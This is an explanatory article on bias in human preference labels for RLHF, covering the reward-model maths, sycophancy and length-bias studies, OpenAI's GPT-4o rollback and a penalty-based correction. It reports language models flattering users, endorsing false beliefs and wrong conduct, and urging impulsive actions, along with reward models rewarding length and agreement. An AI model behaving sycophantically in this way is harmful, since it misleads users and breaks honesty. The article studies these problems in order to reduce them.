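# Reducing bias in human feedback for RLHF with rating guidelines and label filtering

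## How human ratings train a language model, and how bias differs from noise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which response to a prompt is better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. RLHF became widely known through InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

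If many of the raters who judge a model's responses share a habit, the model can pick it up. For example, if raters lean towards long answers, the trained model will tend to write long answers. Two common remedies are to give raters written guidelines on what a good response is, and to remove or correct doubtful labels afterwards. How much either remedy helps depends a good deal on whether the raters' mistakes are scattered or all lean the same way.

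### From two responses to a trained policy

RLHF usually starts from a language model that has learned from a large body of text and then from examples of good responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote many of these examples. Developers then have the model produce two responses to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) represents it as the prompt, the first response, the second response, and a 0 or 1 showing which response won.

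Developers ask for comparisons because, according to Lambert, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The label is only relative, though, so the winner may just be the less wrong of two wrong responses. Many rating interfaces also ask how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

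Raters can also rank several responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. These pairs are far from independent, since a rater who misjudges one of the nine responses can get up to eight of them wrong. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together as one training item.

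People cannot rate every response that a model produces during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the raters. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score. The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

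$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second form. As Lambert points out, only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Two equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

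Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. With $y_w$ for the response that the rater preferred and $y_l$ for the other, this means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all the labels. If the reward model already puts the preferred response ahead by 2, the loss on that label is about 0.13. If it puts that response behind by 2, the loss is about 2.13, and the label pulls on the scores roughly seven times as hard. So the labels that contradict the current scores have the most influence. That is what one wants when the scores are wrong, and it is a problem when the label is.

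The loss does not include the rater's reason for choosing a response. If longer responses win more often than their quality warrants, a reward model that adds a little to the score for length will predict the labels better than one that does not, so training will push the model to favor length.

In the last step the developers train the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

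$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

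The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response scores 0.2 above another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of about 7.4. Small differences in score can therefore matter a lot, and no rater checks whether they are mistaken. The roughly 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for this stage of InstructGPT had no human labels.

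Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the same preference labels, without a separate reward model. It scores each response with $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more likely the policy has made the response than it was at the start of training, and uses that score in the same Bradley-Terry loss. Because both methods learn from these labels, bad labels harm the policy under either one.

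### Random error and systematic bias

Suppose that one response in each pair is better by a standard the developers care about. (People disagree about whose standard that should be, and raters sometimes disagree because their tastes differ, without either being mistaken.) A rater can fail to pick the better response in two different ways.

Random errors differ from rater to rater. One person misreads the prompt, another is tired, and a third clicks the wrong button. These errors tend to cancel out when many labels are combined. Systematic bias pushes many labels in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. Two examples are length bias, a preference for longer responses whatever their quality, and a preference for sycophantic responses, which agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

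Majority voting reduces noise when raters err independently. If three such raters each err on 20% of items, the majority is wrong when exactly two err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, or when all three do, which has a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008. The majority's error rate is therefore 10.4%, about half that of a single rater, and adding raters keeps lowering it.

In a second case, the raters make no random mistakes but share a bias toward longer responses. On 20% of items, the longer response is worse and every rater picks it. Each rater is still wrong on 20% of items, and so is the majority, because the second and third raters repeat the first one's mistakes.

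| Raters per item | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, shared length bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 20% |
| 9 | about 2% | 20% |
| 25 | about 0.04% | 20% |

Paying nine people to judge every pair is expensive, but the reward model does some of this averaging itself, across many similar items. With enough labels that carry a 20% random error, the best-fitting scores put the better response ahead by about 1.39, the gap at which the Bradley-Terry formula gives 80%. The random errors shrink the gap between the scores but leave their order correct. The shared bias makes the worse response win every time on a set of items that have a visible feature in common. The reward model can learn that feature and apply it when scoring responses that no rater has seen.

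In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta demonstrated the difference between bias and noise with a simulation. They generated 3,000 items whose correct labels they knew, corrupted the labels as human coders might, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of them. They tested it on the remaining 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels. When the corruption was random, the network did better against the correct labels, because it had ignored much of the noise and some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the test labels.

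When the simulated coder instead overused one of the five possible labels, the network learned the overuse as if it were a real pattern. Where the overuse was strong, the network's measured accuracy was too high because the test labels contained the same fault. Similarly, in RLHF, a developer who tests a reward model on held-out labels from the raters who labeled its training data will give it credit for reproducing their bias.

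Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of raters in the fifth group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups. The small drop is good evidence that the models had not just memorised the quirks of particular raters. But the test could not reveal a bias shared by all five groups, because the raters in the fifth group would have had it too.

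With random error, a developer needs more labels to detect the same signal, and in a small dataset the errors may not cancel out. Collecting more labels of the same kind reduces the effect of random error, but it doesn't correct a bias that raters share.

### Agreement as a measure of quality

Developers usually cannot look up the correct label, so they check their raters against each other. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Two of the independent raters from the example agree on 68% of items, because both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Two of the raters with the shared length bias agree on 100%, so a developer who picked the pool with the higher agreement rate would pick the biased one.

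Raw agreement has another well-known flaw, which is that some of it comes from luck. Two people who flip coins over every pair will agree half the time. Where one label is much more common than the other, luck does even more. Two raters who each mark a random 95% of responses as safe will agree on about 90% of them without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

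where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two raters who mark responses as safe at random drop from 90% to a kappa of 0, which is the verdict they deserve.

Kappa does not correct for a bias that raters share. If the better response is equally likely to appear first or second, chance agreement is 50%, so the independent raters get a kappa of (0.68 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.36 and the biased raters get 1. By the rule of thumb that Reidsma and Carletta criticise, data with a kappa of 0.8 counts as reliable and anything below 0.67 is suspect, so the independent pool fails and the biased pool passes. Yet a majority vote of nine raters is right about 98% of the time in the independent pool and 80% of the time in the biased one.

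So low agreement need not mean poor training data. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) similarly found in simulations that a trained model can perform better than the agreement between its labellers would suggest.

The raters who produced the training labels for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all their disagreement came from independent mistakes at a common rate, each rater would be wrong on about 16% of pairs. That is a guess about their random error only, because they could also share any amount of bias without changing the agreement rate. A second group of raters, who had not gone through OpenAI's screening test, agreed more often, at 77.3%. They may have been more careful or had more habits in common, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which.

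Examining the disagreements between raters can reveal some of what an overall agreement figure hides. Artstein, in a chapter on agreement between annotators, recommends using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to decide whether to accept it. Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two raters differ and testing whether their labels are still correlated. Purely random mistakes should leave no correlation, so finding one suggests a pattern that a model could learn. This test can work when some raters have a habit that others lack. If every rater has the habit, it produces no disagreements to examine, and developers need a comparison from outside the pool, such as gold labels from experts or a direct count of how often the longer response wins.

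### Where guidelines and filters act

Rating guidelines address bias before raters assign labels. According to Lambert, a developer that buys preference data agrees with the supplier on detailed instructions, including priorities and corner cases, before the main collection begins. In principle, these instructions can reduce a bias that raters share, for instance by directing all of them to give no credit for extra length. This only works for biases that somebody has thought of, and Lambert lists sycophancy among the habits that developers often leave out of their written criteria. Because all the raters follow the same guidelines, a mistake in them also creates a new systematic bias, and the high agreement between raters makes the biased labels look reliable.

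Filtering acts on labels that already exist. A developer picks a rule, such as disagreement with other raters or with gold labels, and removes or reverses the labels it flags. Dropping raters who often disagree with the majority is a sensible way to reduce random error. But if most raters favour the longer response, the same rule removes the few who do not.

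## Biases measured in human ratings and how training amplifies them

Researchers usually find that the biases raters share are small. Raters choose flattering or slightly longer responses somewhat more often than they should, and someone reading a few hundred labels might not notice. Training can greatly amplify these biases, because the policy moves towards anything that raises its score until the penalty for moving away from its starting point stops it.

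### What predicts a rater's choice

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in preference labels. They drew 15,000 random pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a preference dataset from Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness, conciseness and authoritative tone. Two of the other features covered how well a response agreed with the preferences, biases and beliefs the user had stated or implied.

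Each comparison became a value $\phi_i$ of +1, −1 or 0, with 0 for a tie. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, and each coefficient $\alpha_i$ is the amount that one feature adds to the difference in score. The regression predicted held-out labels with 71.3% accuracy. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%, so the features seem to cover much of what is predictable in these labels.

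The presence or absence of any one feature changed a response's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, so a response that better matched the user's views would win at most about 56% of the time instead of 50%, all else equal. Though this effect is small, matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of winning, even when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or hid one of the other features. Authoritative wording was sometimes a stronger predictor. Truthfulness also helped a response win. Rewarding both qualities is a problem only when a truthful response can't match the user's views.

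The analysis has some weak points. It relied on GPT-4 to judge the features, although the researchers checked its work by hand and got similar results with another model. It did not include length as a feature. The agreement features are worded to cover both the user's preferences and their beliefs, so a response that simply did what the user wanted would count as a match, just like one that endorsed a falsehood.

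Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues avoids this last ambiguity. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowd workers without internet access then chose between a response that explained the user's mistake and one that convincingly agreed with it. Five workers judged each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

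The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, trained partly on the hh-rlhf labels, preferred a sycophantic response to an unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the sycophantic response 45% of the time. This was a stress test in which each sycophantic response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, but training also pushes a policy toward high-scoring responses.

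### Longer responses

Measurements of length bias vary a lot with the method. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that in a set of human preference labels, the preferred answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which examined judgements of multilingual answers, counted how often the longer answer won. When the two answers differed by 40 to 100 words, language models acting as judges chose the longer one about 60% of the time, and people favoured it slightly more than the models did. This preference grew with the difference in length up to about 100 words and then weakened.

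An average over a whole dataset can hide a preference of this size, because many pairs contain two responses of similar length. But neither figure isolates length bias, since a longer answer may win because it contains more useful information. To separate the effect of length from that of quality, researchers need responses whose quality they know in advance. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a set for legal work by prompting a model to write documents at three levels of quality. Practising attorneys who compared the documents agreed with the intended order about 67% of the time. A set like this could measure length bias if length varied independently of quality.

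The preference for longer responses carries over into training, whatever its source. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward models' scores correlated very strongly with length, and that it was hard to raise the reward with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, without making responses longer. The researchers tried changing the preference data, the reward model's training, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and how the policy samples responses, but none of these changes worked in every setting.

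### How people judge answers that take their side

The crowd workers in the misconception experiment had no stake in the false beliefs they read about. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied people judging responses about their own conduct.

On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done in 39% of cases, while the 11 language models tested apparently did so in about 87%. The article puts the models' rate at "48% higher", but its chart plots differences from the 39% baseline, so the gap appears to be 48 percentage points. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had ruled the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

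Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how people react to such endorsement. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot over eight turns. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, the researchers told the chatbot, GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

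The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the response | Belief of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
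| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

On average, participants rated the sycophantic version's quality 9–15% higher than the critical version's. They also trusted the sycophantic version more, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to use it again. They do not seem to have noticed the flattery, since according to the preprint, participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot described it as objective or fair about as often as those who talked to the critical one.

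The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from dislike of a chatbot that disapproves of everything the user did. A tactful correction might have fared better. All the participants were in the United States, and they rated a single response or conversation on a scale, whereas most preference labels come from choosing between two responses. The results apply most directly to users' ratings of responses about themselves.

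### OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training a GPT-4o update that reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. People who press these buttons are usually judging answers to their own questions and have no rating guidelines to follow. OpenAI's public written standard, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the buttons come with no instruction to apply it.

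The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The thumbs ratings were only one of those changes. The update also altered how the model used its memory of past conversations and drew on fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so the case is only suggestive evidence about them.

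Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, as did a small user trial that tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead because the trial users liked the model. Reidsma and Carletta's simulation had shown the danger of testing a model on data with the same bias as its training data. A user trial that counts thumbs ratings has this flaw when those ratings also feed into the reward.

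By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI promised in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to refine its training techniques and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. It later said it would also test for sycophancy before future launches.

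### How a small bias grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training against a reward model makes a policy more sycophantic. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, and measure it by how often a policy agrees when a prompt contains such a belief.

They begin with the optimal RLHF policy, which reweights the starting model's responses by their reward:

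$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

Here $Z_x(\beta)$ is the average of $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ over the starting model's responses. In this paper $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty strength in the previous section, so a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. For example, a penalty of 0.1 corresponds to $\beta = 10$.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim in a prompt 30% of the time, and the reward depends only on agreement, with an agreeing response scoring 0.5 higher than a correction. The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and training multiplies them by $e^{0.5\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, the factor is 1.65, which raises the odds to 0.71 and the rate of agreement to about 41%. At $\beta = 4$, the factor is 7.39, which raises the odds to 3.17 and the rate to about 76%.

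By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that raters prefer agreement in 62% of comparisons. The table also includes a case with a 56% preference, which is the strongest preference for matching the user's views that is consistent with the hh-rlhf analysis. In another added case, the starting model seldom endorses the claim.

| Raters preferring agreement | Reward gap | Starting rate | Rate at β = 1 | Rate at β = 4 | Rate at β = 10 |
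|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.5 | 30% | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| 56% | 0.24 | 30% | 35% | 53% | 83% |
| 62% | 0.5 | 1% | 1.6% | 7% | 60% |

So a preference of 56 to 44 among raters can produce a policy that agrees with a falsehood five times out of six. This calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and that nothing else affects the reward. In practice, training usually stops short of the optimum, and reward models also give accurate answers higher scores.

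### The covariance theorem and the mean-gap condition

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result, for any reward and any behaviour that one can measure in a response. Let $g(x,y)$ be the measure, for example 1 if the response endorses the false claim and 0 if it does not. Under the optimal policy, the average of $g$ is the starting model's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$ divided by $Z_x(\beta)$. Subtracting the starting average of $g$ leaves

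$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

The covariance is positive when responses that show the behaviour have a higher average weight $e^{\beta r}$ than the others. Training then makes the behaviour more common, whatever it is. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.649 − 1) = 0.136 and $Z$ is 1.195. Their ratio, 0.114, is the rise from 30% to about 41%.

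When optimisation is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the theorem reduces to a comparison of averages. With $p$ for the starting rate of agreement, the rate changes by roughly

$$\beta\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big),$$

where the two terms in the bracket are the average rewards of agreeing and correcting responses. This is the mean-gap condition: under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises if agreement earns more reward on average than correction. For the example at $\beta = 1$ the approximation gives 0.105, not far from the exact 0.114.

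The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the starting model almost never endorses the claim. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely safe from amplification. That holds for weak optimisation, but the last row of the table suggests that it does not hold for strong optimisation. A starting rate of 1% stays below 2% at $\beta = 1$ but reaches 60% at $\beta = 10$.

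Average scores can also mislead under strong optimisation, because the exponential gives the highest scores so much weight. Suppose that half of the starting model's responses agree with the user and score 1. The other half are corrections, of which 90% score 0 and 10% score 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and at $\beta = 0.5$ its rate rises from 50% to 55%. At $\beta = 2$ it falls to 15%, because the few excellent corrections now carry most of the weight. A few very persuasive sycophantic responses could instead raise the rate of agreement.

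A similar theorem covers best-of-N sampling, in which a developer skips the reinforcement learning, draws $N$ responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. If reward depends only on agreement and the starting model agrees 30% of the time, the best of four responses will agree unless all four are corrections, which gives a rate of 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Because this method uses only the ranking, a reward gap of 0.01 raises the rate of agreement as much as a gap of 0.5.

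### From the raters' bias to the reward gap

The theorems take the reward as given. To connect the reward to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they divide the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response by the probability that they prefer the correcting one, and take the logarithm to get the log-odds. They average these log-odds over the pairs to get a bias statistic, $B$.

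If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' preferences exactly and there is unlimited data, the reward gap between agreement and correction equals $B$. A 62% preference on every mixed pair gives log-odds of 0.5 and therefore a gap of 0.5. If the model fits less well, the gap is still at least

$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the model's average error on the probabilities for mixed pairs, and all these probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and an average error of 3 percentage points, the correction is 0.33, so a bias of 0.5 would still leave a gap of at least 0.17.

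Because $B$ averages log-odds, it can disagree with a simple count of wins. Suppose four-fifths of the agreeing responses each win 70% of raters' comparisons against any correction, while the remaining fifth are so absurd that they each win only 2%. Agreement then wins 56% of all comparisons, but its average reward is about 0.1 lower than that of correction. A developer who only counts wins could therefore get the direction of the drift wrong.

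The bias is also towards the user's opinion, whatever it is. Raters may favour responses that agree with a user who calls climate change a hoax, and also responses that agree with a user who exaggerates its effects. So a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a debate can still train the reward model to score agreement highly.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might behave this way because they find the supportive answer kinder or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be worst when users rate responses to their own prompts, as with ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, and using separate raters should reduce it. The paper does not test this conjecture. In the misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues, independent workers still chose some of the sycophantic responses, which indicates that separate raters would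 not remove the bias entirely.

### Testing the theory on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added either a user's hesitant wrong guess or a challenge to a previous answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's position and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with each model.

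On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, responses that agreed with the user had a higher average score than those that corrected the user. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer. On most prompts, the correcting responses scored higher, so according to the theory, training should reduce sycophancy there.

The researchers checked this by splitting the prompts according to whether agreement had scored higher, then applying best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. They also found that one model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. The opposite trends in the best-of-N test may help explain why, when Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the Claude 2 reward model, some kinds of sycophancy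 increased and others decreased, depending on the method.

The 30–40% figure may partly reflect how the reward models respond to style, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. They produced the agreeing responses by instructing a model to support the user and never admit that the user could be wrong, and such responses may sound warmer or more confident than corrections. They did not control for length. The reward models are also small compared with those that large developers probably use. These concerns apply less to the best-of-N result, because its responses came from a model without special instructions.

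### Correcting the reward instead of the labels

The same theory leads to a remedy that leaves every preference label as it is. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\, A(x,y),$$

where $A(x,y)$ is 1 if the response endorses the user's position and 0 otherwise, and the penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief. The right size for the penalty is

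$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m^1_\beta(x)}{m^0_\beta(x)}\right\}.$$

Here $m^1_\beta$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing responses, and $m^0_\beta$ is the same average over its corrections. In the worked example the ratio is $e^{0.5\beta}$, so the penalty is 0.5 at any strength of optimisation. This penalty exactly cancels the reward for agreement, and the policy still endorses the claim 30% of the time. The penalty is zero where the reward already favours correction.

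Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction yields the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model. By this measure, it loses as little as possible of what the policy learned from the labels. Because calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, they also derive a version with a single $\lambda$ for all prompts, which prevents sycophancy from increasing on average.

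The guarantee only stops sycophancy from growing. A starting model that endorses a claim 30% of the time will still do so afterwards, and Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because a response can endorse a belief by leaving things out, and a policy in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It also requires knowing which beliefs are false, which raters often don't know, because penalizing all agreement would penalize the model for correctly telling users they are right.

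Shapira and colleagues analyzed their mitigation theoretically but did not train a policy with their penalty. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether their minimal correction preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty would.

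## What rating guidelines say and how raters learn them

Rating guidelines can reduce a bias before it reaches the labels or the reward, but outsiders rarely see current ones. Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no developer of an open model has released both its full human preference data and its methods for collecting it. Most public guidelines therefore date from 2019 to 2022, when OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind included instructions in their research papers. Lambert still points to the InstructGPT instructions as a popular example.

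### The parts of a guideline document

The InstructGPT guidelines have most of the parts that rating guidelines need. The excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues published begins by defining three qualities. A helpful response follows the user's intention and helps with the task. A truthful one contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. A harmless one causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people and doesn't damage property, the environment or important institutions.

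Almost anyone would accept these definitions, so they give raters little guidance by themselves. The examples under each one are more useful against bias. Under helpfulness, OpenAI told raters to look for responses that don't ramble or repeat the question, which works against length bias. It also told them not to assume that "football" means the American game, which is useful if many raters come from one country. Under truthfulness, the example is a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. Clinton never did, and a good response rejects the premise instead of saying that the matter is unclear. This covers one form of sycophancy, accepting a mistake in the user's question. The excerpt has no example of flattery or praise for a bad plan.

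A rater who looks only for missing information will tend to favour the longer response, so length is hard to handle with a single warning. Under OpenAI's guidelines for book summaries, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters should penalise a summary both for leaving out important details and for including needless small ones. Mercor, a company that supplies raters, defines an accurate response in its sample document *Example RLHF guidelines* partly as one that includes all relevant information, but the definition has no matching penalty for padding.

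Raters also need an order of priority, since one response is often better on one quality and worse on another. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that such choices made consistent labelling difficult even for honest raters, including themselves. Without a stated order, each rater uses their own, and if most of them care more about friendliness than accuracy, the labels will be systematically biased. In a later OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) listed six qualities and told raters to give more weight to those near the top.

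| Guidelines | Order of priority |
|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision, style |
| Ouyang and colleagues, training labels | Helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness |
| Ouyang and colleagues, final evaluations | Truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, with an exception |
| Mercor, sample | Helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness |

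OpenAI had raters use different priorities for training InstructGPT and for evaluating it. The printed excerpt comes from the final evaluations, in which raters usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They were to prefer the more helpful response only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and if the task was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. The raters whose labels trained the reward model put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. How much it should refuse depends on the application, and it might have learned to refuse innocent requests too.

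Rules for ties matter because a rater who must choose between two equally bad responses will decide by some other feature, perhaps length or tone. OpenAI told the InstructGPT evaluators to ask which of two flawed responses was more likely to harm the user, and to mark a tie if the task didn't make that clear. For other borderline cases, it told them to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

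In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic told raters to press a button near the middle of the scale when two responses were about equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. They then dropped from the dataset every comparison with the weakest available preference, so a rater could avoid rewarding either of two bad responses.

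The same Anthropic instructions include worked examples. In one, a user with a cat has just got a dog and asks how to introduce them. The sample responses include a friendly request to describe the pets, a link to an invented website, a confident method with made-up statistics, and advice from an assistant that claims to have a son and several pets. Comments explain what is wrong with each. The best response gives correct advice and admits its limits. Examples like these show raters that a fluent or confident answer can be bad, which a definition of "honest" might not teach them.

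Finally, guidelines can warn raters about known faults. Anthropic told raters that the assistant often made up facts, websites and statistics, and asked them to check specific claims. Even so, Bai and colleagues report that raters often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. This isn't a clean test of the warning, because the warning was on a separate page that raters had to open, and the researchers don't say how many did. They also hadn't expected raters to do much fact-checking.

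### One question and two answers

An invented example shows how these parts fit together. A shopkeeper ending a sale with 20% off everything tells a chatbot that raising the sale prices by 20% will restore the original prices, and asks whether this is a good plan. Response A calls the plan smart and simple, confirms that it will restore the original prices, and suggests explaining it to the staff. Response B reads, in full: "No. You'd end up at 96% of the old price. Divide by 0.8 instead."

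Response B is right. An item that cost £100 sells for £80 in the sale, and adding back 20% of £80 gives £96. Dividing £80 by 0.8 gives the original £100.

If raters have no guidelines beyond a request to pick the better response, those who do the sum will mostly choose B, though some may mark it down for its brusque tone. Many of those who don't do the sum will choose A because it is warmer and more thorough. Few raters in a hurry will choose B, because its only obvious appeal is its brevity. Errors on this pair therefore tend to favour flattering, longer answers.

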